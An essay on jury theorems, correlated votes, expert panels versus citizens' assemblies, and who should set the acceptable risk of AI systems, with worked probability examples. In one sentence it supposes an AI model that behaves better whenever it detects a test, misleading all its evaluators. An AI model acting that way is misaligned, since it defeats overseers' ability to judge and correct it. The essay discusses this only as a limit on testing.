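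Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that voters tend to be right more often than wrong. They argue that a voter who was usually wrong would notice her failures and could start reversing her opinions. That defence is weak when voters judge AI systems, because they would seldom learn of their false alarms.

They also point out that the result may not hold if the good and bad circumstances are not symmetric. Suppose the evidence is sound in 60% of cases, where each voter is right 90% of the time, and misleading in 40%, where each is right 45% of the time. One voter is right 72% of the time. A majority of three is right 75% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only 66% of the time, and the figure for a very large body falls to 60%. Large bodies do worse than one voter here because, when the evidence is mildly misleading, a single voter is still often right by luck, while a large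 majority almost never is.

### Nine experts and the public

Suppose the public's evidence about AI systems is sound in 80% of cases, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. Overall, each voter is right 62% of the time. If the errors of 101 such voters were independent, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. Because they share their evidence, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise it above that ceiling.

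Now suppose that nine experts have seen the developer's test results. Their evidence is sound in 90% of cases, where each is right 80% of the time, and misleading in 10%, where each is right 20% of the time. A majority of nine voters with a competence of 0.8 is right 98.0% of the time, and with a competence of 0.2 it is right 2.0% of the time. The panel's accuracy is therefore

0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.884.

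So the panel is right about 88% of the time and beats a public of any size. But suppose the public gets the same test results and its voters are less competent at reading them, each being right 70% of the time when the results are sound and 30% when they mislead. Then a majority of 101 voters is right about 90% of the time, and even 25 voters do slightly better than the panel.

If the nine experts had only the public's evidence and not the test results, they would be right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the public. Seeing the test results raises either body's accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the choice of body changes it by less than two. In this example, access to the test results therefore matters much more than whether a large body or a panel decides.

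The weak point is the assumption that lay voters can read those results as well as they read the news. If a technical report cut each voter's chance of being right to 0.55 when the evidence is sound and 0.45 when it is misleading, a majority vote of 101 would be right about 77% of the time, which is worse than before they saw the report. It would take more than 400 voters to match the nine experts. Informing the whole electorate would also mean publishing the details of exploits, which helps attackers. A citizens' assembly could read them in confidence, as an expert panel would.

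Adding voters raises the maximum accuracy a group can reach only if the new voters bring new evidence. Dietrich and List contrast jurors who all hear the same testimony with jurors who each inspect the crime scene from a different angle. Outside researchers who each attack a model in their own way are closer to the second group, which is a reason to want many of them. Even then, a feature of the thing being tested can make every test unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient whose physiology has this effect on all virus tests. Similarly, if an AI model behaved better whenever it detected a test, all its testers would get the same false impression of its safety.

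### The effective number of votes

A single number can summarise how much information correlated votes lose. Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If every voter has competence *p*, each score has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the error correlation, the degree to which voters are wrong on the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Any two scores then have covariance *rv*. The share of correct votes among *k* voters is the average of *k* scores, and its variance adds *k* variances to *k*(*k* − 1) covariances and divides by *k*²:

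[*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*] / *k*² = *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If *n* votes were independent, the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, nine votes are worth five independent ones, 101 are worth about nine, and no number of votes is worth more than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is two. A thousand copies of an AI model that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1 and cast one effective vote. Panels of different AI models fall in between, so researchers have to measure *r* to know how many independent votes such a panel is worth.

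The formula assumes that all voters are equally competent and that every pair has the same correlation, although the average correlation is enough to calculate the variance. More importantly, the formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, and the majority's accuracy depends on more than that. For the public in the example above, *r* is about 0.11 and the ceiling is about nine votes. A majority vote among nine independent voters who are each right 62% of the time would be right 77% of the time, close to the true figure of 80%. The formula is a much less accurate guide in the lopsided case, where a large body falls to 60%. It gives a ceiling of about four votes there, but a majority vote among even three independent voters with the same average competence would be right 81% of the time.

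*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) explains that a group of correlated voters can even do worse than one of its own members. By the paper's formula, if three jurors each have a competence of 0.6 and their votes have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right 57.6% of the time, compared with 60% for a single juror. All three are right together 43.2% of the time. When they split 2–1, the majority is right in 14.4% of all cases and wrong in 21.6%, so the lone dissenter is right more often. Judging by the effective number of votes, which is 1.5, three jurors would wrongly appear a little better than one.

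In the same model, enlarging a correlated jury can lower its accuracy. Kaniovski and Zaigraev recommend the model for committees and expert groups because it permits only very small correlations when a jury is large. This limit comes from the model's assumption that three or more voters have no correlation beyond what the pairs imply. The limit does not apply to the public in the example, whose votes have a correlation of 0.11 at any size.

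### Opinion leaders

Voters also influence one another directly. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, one person is an opinion leader, and each of the others copies the leader's judgement with some probability *f* and otherwise judges alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has competence *p*. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − *f*)*p*. A large body can overrule a mistaken leader only if this exceeds one half, so it needs

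*f* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

If *p* is 0.6, the limit on deference is one in six. Below that, a very large body is still almost certain to be right. Above it, the body is right when the leader is right, which is 60% of the time, so even millions of voters are no more accurate than one.

Whether copying a leader makes a group less accurate depends on the leader. Suppose each follower alone would be right 45% of the time and the leader is right 80% of the time. Without the leader, a large body would nearly always be wrong. If each member copies the leader 10% of the time, the body will be right about 80% of the time. Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable under some conditions. According to Kaniovski and Zaigraev, Mulligan found in 2024 that unlimited influence is never best in a model where a leader's influence makes voters more competent but less independent.

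For AI systems, the leader might be a famous scientist or the evaluator whose report everyone quotes. An electorate with nobody else to listen to may do well to follow a good evaluator. But the informational argument for deferring to the electorate then has little to do with the number of voters, and a court or regulator could get the same information by reading the evaluator's report.

### When large correlated bodies still succeed

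Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives three conditions under which a very large body is almost certainly right even though its votes are correlated. First, each person's vote must point the right way on average, which for a yes-or-no question means that competence stays above one half by some margin. Second, individual errors must not become too erratic as the body grows, which is always true of yes-or-no votes. Third, the average correlation between pairs of voters must shrink towards zero. The variance of the average vote then shrinks towards zero, by the same calculation that gives the effective number of votes, so the average almost certainly falls on the correct side.

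A body can tolerate strong correlations if they are local, because the effect depends on the average correlation across all pairs of voters. If each of a million voters has a correlation of 0.5 with 100 friends and colleagues and none with anyone else, their votes are worth about 19,600 independent ones. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.01, the million votes are worth 100. A newspaper or an evaluator that sways everyone slightly therefore reduces the value of the votes far more than many small circles of friends who nearly always agree.

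Pivato shows that many social networks satisfy his condition, including some in which a few people have an enormous number of contacts. He also models deliberation as each person moving towards a weighted average of other people's opinions. A body that would have succeeded before deliberating still succeeds afterwards, as long as each person's total influence on the others stays within a fixed limit as the body grows. He calls people who exceed this limit "demagogues".

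He doubts that real democracies meet these conditions. People choose friends who already agree with them, and a few media companies supply most of the news. Voters also share biases, such as fearing spectacular risks more than common ones, and a strong enough bias stops their votes from being correct on average. Trust in the crowd can also defeat itself, because a voter who expects the crowd to get the answer right has no reason to study the question, and a crowd of such voters will get it wrong. For judgements about AI systems, shared evidence is probably the most serious of these obstacles, because a few developers and testing offices produce most of what anyone knows about a new model.

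When groups of voters tend to make the same mistakes, a better voting rule can recover some of the lost accuracy. Pivato cites a 1986 result by Owen that an indirect vote, in which each group first settles its own position, can be more reliable than a direct vote. Suppose a panel has nine AI judges that are each right 70% of the time, and five are identical copies of one model while the other four are independent. In a direct vote, the five copies always form a majority, so the panel is right 70% of the time. If the copies share one vote, the panel has five independent votes and is right 84% of the time. This works only if whoever designs the vote knows which judges make the same mistakes.

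### How many votes should it take to withdraw a system?

A system meets the threshold for withdrawal when the probability that it is unsafe reaches *A*/(*A* + *L*), where *L* is the loss from clearing an unsafe system and *A* is the loss from withdrawing a safe one. If the voters are independent and equally competent, that threshold can be converted into a number of votes.

Let *s* be the odds that the system is safe before anyone votes. Each vote shifts those odds by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*), as in the weighted vote, so if *m* of the *k* voters say "unsafe", the body should withdraw the system when

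*m* > *k*/2 + log(*s* × *A*/*L*) / (2 × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

The size of the body appears only in the first term, so the severity of each error and the starting odds move the threshold by a fixed number of votes. Suppose a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the starting odds are even and each voter is right 70% of the time. Two "unsafe" votes should then be enough for withdrawal in a body of nine, while a body of 101 needs 48, which is nearly a majority. In both, the system stays in use only if "safe" leads by at least seven votes. A difference in severity that should greatly change a small panel's voting rule therefore barely changes the rule for a large body of independent voters.

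When voters share evidence, a lead of seven votes, or even a million, means much less. In the earlier example, the public's evidence is sound 80% of the time. If it misleads equally often about safe and unsafe systems, even a unanimous vote from an enormous public changes the odds by a factor of only 0.8/0.2 = 4, because the vote shows only which way the evidence points. One independent voter who is right 80% of the time would change them just as much. Dietrich and List prove a related result for criminal trials. Depending on how demanding the standard is, even a unanimous jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is.

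This can make the choice of voting threshold irrelevant. Suppose 5 in 100 systems are unsafe and clearing an unsafe system is again 99 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, so a system should be withdrawn if its chance of being unsafe is above 1%. A unanimous "safe" vote from the public lowers that chance from 5% to about 1.3%, and the system should still be withdrawn. If the public had the developer's test results, which are sound 90% of the time, the same vote would lower the chance to about 0.6%, and the system could stay in use. The public in the first case needs better evidence, and changing the voting rule can't make up for the lack of it.

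### Unanimity and strategic voting

A cautious designer might let a system stay in use only if every member of a panel votes "safe". If the panel has nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before they vote, this rule is correct when clearing an unsafe system is between about 377 and 2,050 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If the members vote honestly, the panel will clear about one in 50,000 unsafe systems and reject 96% of safe ones.

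But David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996 that members who care only about reaching the right verdict may have a reason to vote against their own judgement. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a rational member should ask what would be true in that case. Under simple majority rule in a panel of nine, a vote is decisive when the other eight split 4–4. If the starting odds are even and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the eight votes cancel out and the member should vote according to their own judgement. When the voting rule does not fit the odds and the harm from each kind of error, it can be better for the member to vote against that judgement.

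Unanimity is the extreme case, and Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that it produces worse jury verdicts. Suppose a member of a nine-person panel judges from her own reading of the evidence that a system is unsafe, and thinks both errors equally bad. Her vote matters only if the other eight all vote "safe". If they vote honestly, eight readings against one put the odds at about 377 to 1 in favour of safety, so she should vote "safe" too. But if all nine reason this way, they always vote "safe" and their votes carry no information, which gives her a reason to vote on her own reading after all.

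The panel reaches equilibrium when members whose own reading is "unsafe" still vote "safe" about 77% of the time. At that rate, eight "safe" votes exactly offset a member's own "unsafe" reading, so nobody gains by voting differently. The panel then clears about 20% of unsafe systems and rejects about 48% of safe ones, whereas honest voting under simple majority rule would have kept both errors at about 10%. Enlarging the panel does not help, because the rate of false clearance rises gradually towards 23%.

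The damage occurs because the rule does not match the members' view of the costs. If they agreed with the designer that a false clearance was 1,000 times as bad, they would have reason to vote honestly, and unanimity would work as intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literature's general remedy is to adjust the voting rule until honest voting is rational again. Pivato cites a 1998 theorem by McLennan that explains why this can work. If all members want the right answer, and their voting strategies together make it as likely as possible, no member can gain by voting differently.

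It is unclear how often people vote strategically. Many will not work through the reasoning, and some will care about giving their honest opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that even a slight preference for honesty is usually enough to make people vote honestly in a large body, where a single vote has almost no chance of being decisive. Strategic voting is therefore a greater danger in an expert panel than in an electorate. But the members of a nine-person panel can guard against it simply by telling each other what they have found before they vote.

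## The argument over who may set the acceptable risk

Jury theorems assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Some parts of a safety verdict are factual questions that meet this condition, such as whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers anything they could not get from weaker models, or how many hospitals a given attack could disable. It is much less clear that "one such attack every ten years is an acceptable risk to take for this model" is true or false before a body votes on it.

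Philosophers disagree about whether judgements of acceptable risk have answers independent of what anyone thinks. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that this is awkward for those who want the public to decide. A common reason for letting the public choose the values built into AI systems is that nobody can be sure which values are correct, or whether any are. But anyone who uses Condorcet's theorem to show that the public chooses well has to assume that correct values exist. If they do, the theorem can also be used to support a vote among moral experts.

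There is an answer to the related question of how much risk the people exposed to a system would accept if they understood its benefits and dangers. Their votes on that question would be direct evidence of their own attitudes, which a panel could only guess at. *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons, 2022) replies to a similar objection that María Pía Méndez raised to rule by the well informed, that a well-informed but homogeneous group lacks reliable access to what less informed citizens want. Surveys could provide some of that information, but they would not show that a majority is entitled to impose the risk it accepts on a minority that does not.

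### Brennan's case for competent rulers

Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends epistocracy, or rule by people who know enough to rule well. He starts with three juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that the defendants have no duty to accept these verdicts, even correct ones, because of how the juries reached them. From this he draws the competence principle that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, when those deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or make the decision in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Elections can have all these effects, so he would let only sufficiently competent citizens vote.

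Brennan's principle would count against a referendum on an AI model if most voters had not looked at the evidence. It applies equally to small bodies. If Anthropic's account of the evidence behind the June directive is accurate, the officials' decision looks unjust by this principle, whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous.

David Estlund has accused epistocrats of an "expert/boss fallacy", which *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* explains as thinking that expertise is enough to entitle someone to power over others. The competence principle seems to escape this charge, because it only excludes incompetent people from ruling. Similarly, a surgeon's lack of skill is a good reason to bar her from operating, even though skill alone wouldn't give her the right to operate on you.

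### Who can reasonably object

Estlund makes a more developed objection in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), directed at John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He grants for the sake of argument that some people are wiser than others, and that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, but he denies that this justifies giving the educated more power. He argues that political arrangements must be justifiable in terms that nobody can reasonably reject, and that people can reasonably reject the claim that the educated would rule better.

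They argue that the educated may differ from everyone else in ways that cancel the benefit of education. If most graduates are rich, for example, they may overlook what poor people know. A defender of Mill could fix this by giving the extra votes to a subset of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender. But a critic may still suspect that the subset contains a larger share of racists than the population does, which nobody can easily check, or that it has some harmful trait no one has thought of yet. Estlund thinks that, given the history of privileged rulers, such suspicions are not crazy or malicious, and that they do not have to be true to defeat the proposal.

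Ingham and Wiens argue more generally, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, that choosing voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased group. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about safety worried least about catastrophe. A panel of machine-learning researchers might therefore accept more risk than a panel of safety specialists, so whoever sets the panel's qualifications may also be determining its verdict. Specialists may worry more because they understand the danger, or because people who already feared AI chose to specialise in it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

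Estlund is not sure he would reject the extra power that judges and appointed officials hold, so a panel appointed by an accountable government could be compatible with his argument, provided its authority doesn't rest on the claim that its members know best. He also can't support giving extra votes to people who have suffered an injustice on the ground that they see it more clearly, since others could reasonably suspect that the experience distorted their judgement. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager gets no extra say for having had attackers shut down the hospital's computers.

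Brennan allows that epistocracy may fail Estlund's test and so be unjust, but argues that universal suffrage is worse because it subjects people to incompetent rule. In a later article, *Does the demographic objection to epistocracy succeed*, he responds to two versions of the demographic objection. The first holds that unequal representation is inherently unfair, and he replies that a concern for fair procedure does not lead to equal votes for all. The second holds that epistocracy would harm people who are already disadvantaged, and he replies that some forms of it avoid this problem. Neither reply fully answers Estlund's claim that a reasonable suspicion is enough.

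The comparative answer has some force against a referendum but much less against a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery and then spend days hearing evidence. Nobody has to pick them for their wisdom, which removes Estlund's objection, and the organisers can try to give them the competence Brennan asks for.

Hélène Landemore defends democracy by the epistocrats' own standard, the quality of decisions. She argues that inclusive bodies decide better than small groups of experts because their members think in more varied ways. Her argument relies on Hong and Page's theorem, and it is doubtful how far that theorem applies to votes about safety. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, also cite Benson's 2021 proposal that diversity brings diminishing returns as problems grow in scope and complexity. Brennan's principle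 implies another objection to Landemore. He says that a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence gains nothing from learning that most juries are competent. Similarly, showing that inclusive bodies usually decide well would not justify enforcing a decision that one of them made badly.

Estlund, though he opposes epistocracy, also points out that even if discussion among many different people improves a decision, a small group could listen to the discussion and then vote alone. Landemore's argument therefore supports wide consultation more directly than it supports equal votes.

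### Experts who weigh harms without saying so

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments by sticking to the facts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. If Rudner is right, an expert panel cannot leave all value judgments to the public, even if it rules only on facts.

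In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen contends that philosophers trust the argument too much and defends two objections to it. The first, from Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to accept or reject them. The second, from Isaac Levi, is that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action require value judgements.

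Jeffrey's objection is good advice for a panel, but it does not defend one that votes "safe" or "unsafe", because such a vote accepts or rejects a hypothesis and may lead directly to action. A panel that reported only the probability *p* that a system is unsafe would leave others to compare it with *A*/(*A* + *L*), the threshold that depends on how bad each kind of error is. Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. The panel could reduce this problem by giving a range, but it would still have to decide how wide to make it.

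Value judgements also enter earlier. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error bear on the choice of method, the description of data and their interpretation. Suppose evaluators try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from an AI model. It gives clearly dangerous help in 12 cases, and the evaluators cannot agree about another 25. The failure rate is 1.2% if they count the disputed cases as harmless and 3.7% if they count them as harmful. If the limit is 2%, that choice determines whether the model passes, and the panel may see only the final percentage.

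Experts still should not believe whatever suits them. Douglas's *Values in Science* discusses a distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. An evaluator who calls a model safe because she wants it to stay in use gives her values a direct role, and nobody should trust the result. Her values play an indirect role if she asks for more evidence because an error could kill people. She may then be doing her job well, but the public might have asked for a different amount of evidence.

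### A public threshold and an expert test

The usual compromise lets the public set the acceptable risk and a panel judge whether a system stays within it. Xiyue (2026) proposes a careful version in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Citizens' assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it will bear, and set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent and specialised and the details may be dangerous to share. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the institutions had acted legitimately. If emergency limits had been in place in June, officials could have known whether they were allowed to take Fable 5 offline on verbal evidence and for how long.

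Suppose an assembly decides that a model may cause at most one serious failure per million uses. If a panel runs *n* independent tests that represent real use, a model exactly at that limit passes all of them with probability

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

The panel needs about 3 million tests without a failure to get the chance that an unsafe model passes them all below 5%, and about 4.6 million to get it below 1%. The assembly's limit does not specify which percentage to use, so the panel has to choose, and its choice determines how often an unsafe model gets through. If the panel can run only 100,000 tests, a model that fails ten times as often as the limit allows still has a 37% chance of passing them all.

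The problem gets worse as the public's limit gets stricter, because the verdict then rests more on the experts' discretion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that, below some failure rate, no benchmark of feasible size can certify that a model is safe enough, and that developers should then rely on other evidence. This could include studies of the model's inner workings, trials of how much the model helps people do harm, and structured expert opinion. The paper notes that these still lack a comparable statistical treatment.

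Measuring harm also requires value judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of harms from negligible to catastrophic. The scale covered ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, civil rights and privacy, so before the experts could make their factual estimates, its designers had to decide which financial losses belonged at the same level as which injuries and rights violations. The designers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion, which left a gap above the "severe" range, which ended at $10 billion.

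Even counting injuries requires a choice about how to weigh them. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. Both cases total 365 days of disability, but under one of the value systems he described, the first is worse because each additional day harms the same person more than the day before. If an assembly limits only the total, whoever calculates it must decide whether to count the first case as worse.

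Experts also influence the public's choice of limit. Nobody can sensibly choose one without knowing what people would have to give up to meet it, and experts supply most of that information. An assembly would probably accept a looser limit if it believed Anthropic's claim that no developer can yet build unbreakable guardrails, but it might not if it heard from a sceptic. The limit can then distort experts' estimates of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, and recommends that for now they inform decisions about AI without determining them.

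An assembly could limit the damage by instructing the panel on how much risk is too much, how sure the panel must be, and which way to count unclear cases. The panel could also publish its result under each way of counting. The assembly cannot foresee every choice, so the panel should be able to send new ones back to it.

### The dispute about AI developers

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that the public has been left out of deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable. They say democratic institutions largely made that decision for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies in the United States, with experts advising. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. With AI, they argue, companies and AI safety organisations have made the decision themselves, using an arms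 race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards for military systems.

The complaint has some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 0% for how it had defined its risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that the company had asked the public what risks they would accept or asked regulators what counts as acceptable. But not all technologists want to set the limits themselves. Amodei's proposal would give the power to a federal agency. In a 2024 survey of AI experts cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

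A third party need not be the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists members of the affected public among those who should help define acceptable risk, but it lists only developers' teams, researchers and risk-management experts for the problem of how to trade off competing goals in deployment decisions. Many people may be content with that. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or industry to handle AI guardrails. But people can trust experts to handle guardrails and still want a say in how much harm the experts must prevent.

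Steingrüber and Baum ask what would make expert control wrong even if it produced good results, and their best candidate is coercion. Advocates of democratic control would have to show that the people who set an AI's values can coerce its users, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not prevent or justify it by other means. They see problems with all four claims. An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce users who can easily switch assistants or go to the shop. Democratic procedures rest on values of their own, such as equality, which someone may reject. And the values everyone can agree on may be too minimal to regulate an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and favour combining them, with safeguards against monopoly.

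Their paper is about the values an AI follows, not whether it is safe, and this difference strengthens the democratic side. A user who dislikes one model's values can often switch to another, but neither switching models nor more competition between developers would protect the owner of a computer that attackers break into with Fable 5's help. That doesn't prove she is entitled to a vote, but whoever sets the acceptable risk owes her a better justification than that she could use a different model.

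### What citizens have been asked

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of them to resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The lottery could correct for the volunteers' higher level of education, but not for any other differences between them and the thousands who never replied.

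The organisers asked the members to choose the most important issues and write proposals. The members wrote 20, including a federal office for AI, a label for human-made work, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. None set a limit on how much risk an AI system may pose. The proposals were also not binding, since the organisers offered them as a basis for academic and political debate.

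The assembly also shows how hard it is to inform citizens without steering them. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture, which partly covered Swiss AI initiatives, and spoke again the next day. The members later called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. But they also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and what they learned may have given them good reason to change their minds. Because there was only one assembly with one set of speakers, nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from persuasion.

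Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tried a method that could reach far more people. They had 746 participants help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities by joining a discussion, sending an AI agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part in person. But those who took part in person talked only to AI agents playing other citizens, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would settle a real disagreement with each other. In separate simulations, agents gained influence over the outcome when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Dividing a budget also shows which dangers people put first but not how much danger they would accept.

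Governments have also kept citizen panels advisory. About 150 randomly selected Europeans recently gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after discussions that included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that these recommendations will "inform" the Commission's work.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes an assembly with more leverage. A representative group of 100 Americans chosen at random would train for three months and then select three "constitutions", documents that describe the values a model should follow. Developers would have to train models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. CAISI, the government's testing office, would probably help compile and vet the training material. It would also assess the candidate constitutions for undue risks, and could reconvene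 the citizens if it found that new capabilities had made their choice inadequate. The citizens would make the final choice, but they would depend on CAISI to identify the risks and to decide when that choice needed revisiting.

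## Studies in which lay groups and experts judged the same cases

How much pooling judgments helps depends on how often voters are right and how often they are wrong on the same cases. Researchers can measure both most directly by giving the same cases to lay people and experts. To compare the groups' accuracy, they also need the right answers, and they often have to use the experts' own verdicts instead.

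### Crowds and fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether small groups of ordinary Americans could do the work of professional fact-checkers. Facebook gave the researchers links to 796 articles that its software had selected, favouring those that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. They dropped dead links and articles whose opening made no factual claim, then drew 207 of the rest at random. Three freelance fact-checkers researched each article online for up to 30 minutes and rated its accuracy.

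Separately, 1,128 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 20 articles each. Half of them saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's name. A rating took about 36 seconds on average.

The fact-checkers did not agree especially well with each other. The average correlation between two of them was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three put an article in the same category (such as "true" or "misleading") only 49% of the time. Allen and colleagues used 0.62 as their benchmark and tested how large a crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, was needed for its average rating to match the fact-checkers' average equally well. Eight people were enough when raters saw the publisher, since their correlation of 0.58 was not significantly below the benchmark. Twelve were needed when raters did not see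 the publisher. A crowd of 22 that saw the publisher reached 0.66, significantly above the benchmark.

This comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one checker's ratings and therefore easier to correlate with. If the three checkers' ratings vary by similar amounts, a correlation of 0.58 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.50 with a typical checker, and 0.66 implies about 0.57. By the standard applied to the fact-checkers themselves, the crowd came close to a professional's performance but did not exceed it. That is still impressive for eight people who together spent less than five minutes on an article.

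When shown one true article and one that was not, 26 raters who saw the publisher scored the true one higher 86% of the time, and larger crowds did little better. If the raters' errors had been independent, accuracy should have kept rising as crowds grew. Part of the shortfall probably comes from misconceptions the raters shared, and part from disagreement among the fact-checkers. Crowds levelled off at 90% to 92% on the 102 articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, and at 74% to 78% on the other 105.

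The study also offers evidence on whether to select voters for competence. Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking all agreed more with the fact-checkers. A crowd of 26 drawn from only one of these groups did not do significantly better than a mixed one, but selection roughly halved the number of people needed to reach the benchmark. This fits the theory, in which weaker members do the most harm in a small body.

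It is doubtful how far the result carries over to AI safety. Most adults have read thousands of headlines and can often tell when one is implausible, but few have comparable experience with reports of software exploits. The study also treated the fact-checkers' judgments as the truth and counted the crowd as wrong whenever it disagreed with them, so it could show that lay people approximate experts but not that they correct them. Allen and colleagues add that their raters were not a representative sample of Americans, that the researchers could not audit Facebook's selection, and that results might differ when the facts are changing fast, which they do in the first days after a model's release.

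The researchers assigned articles to raters at random, so an organised group could not target an article it wanted to promote or suppress. This would be worth copying for AI systems, because if volunteers could choose which systems to rate, a developer's fans or competitors could target that developer's systems.

### Judges and juries

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that had gone to juries. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. They asked judges to record their own verdict on a questionnaire before the jury gave its decision.

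The two studies, half a century apart, found similar rates of agreement. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones, if half of the hung juries count as convictions and half as acquittals. In both studies, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 19% of all trials, while it convicted when the judge would have acquitted in only 3% of the earlier trials and 6% of the later ones. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) likewise describes the disagreements as overwhelmingly towards leniency by the jury. Agreement also varied widely by place, from 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington, perhaps partly because prosecutors and defence lawyers in each place sent different kinds of case to trial.

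Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements between judges and juries, which is the explanation a supporter of expert panels might expect. Most of the difference seemed to come from how much proof each required. Where judges rated the evidence as middling, the jury acquitted in 35 cases in which the judge would have convicted, and the reverse happened in only 10. Where judges thought the evidence was weak, the pattern changed direction. Juries convicted in five cases in which the judge would have acquitted, and the reverse never happened.

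For the same reason, two bodies could interpret a test report identically and still disagree about whether an AI system is safe. Someone who saw only their verdicts could mistake this for a difference in competence.

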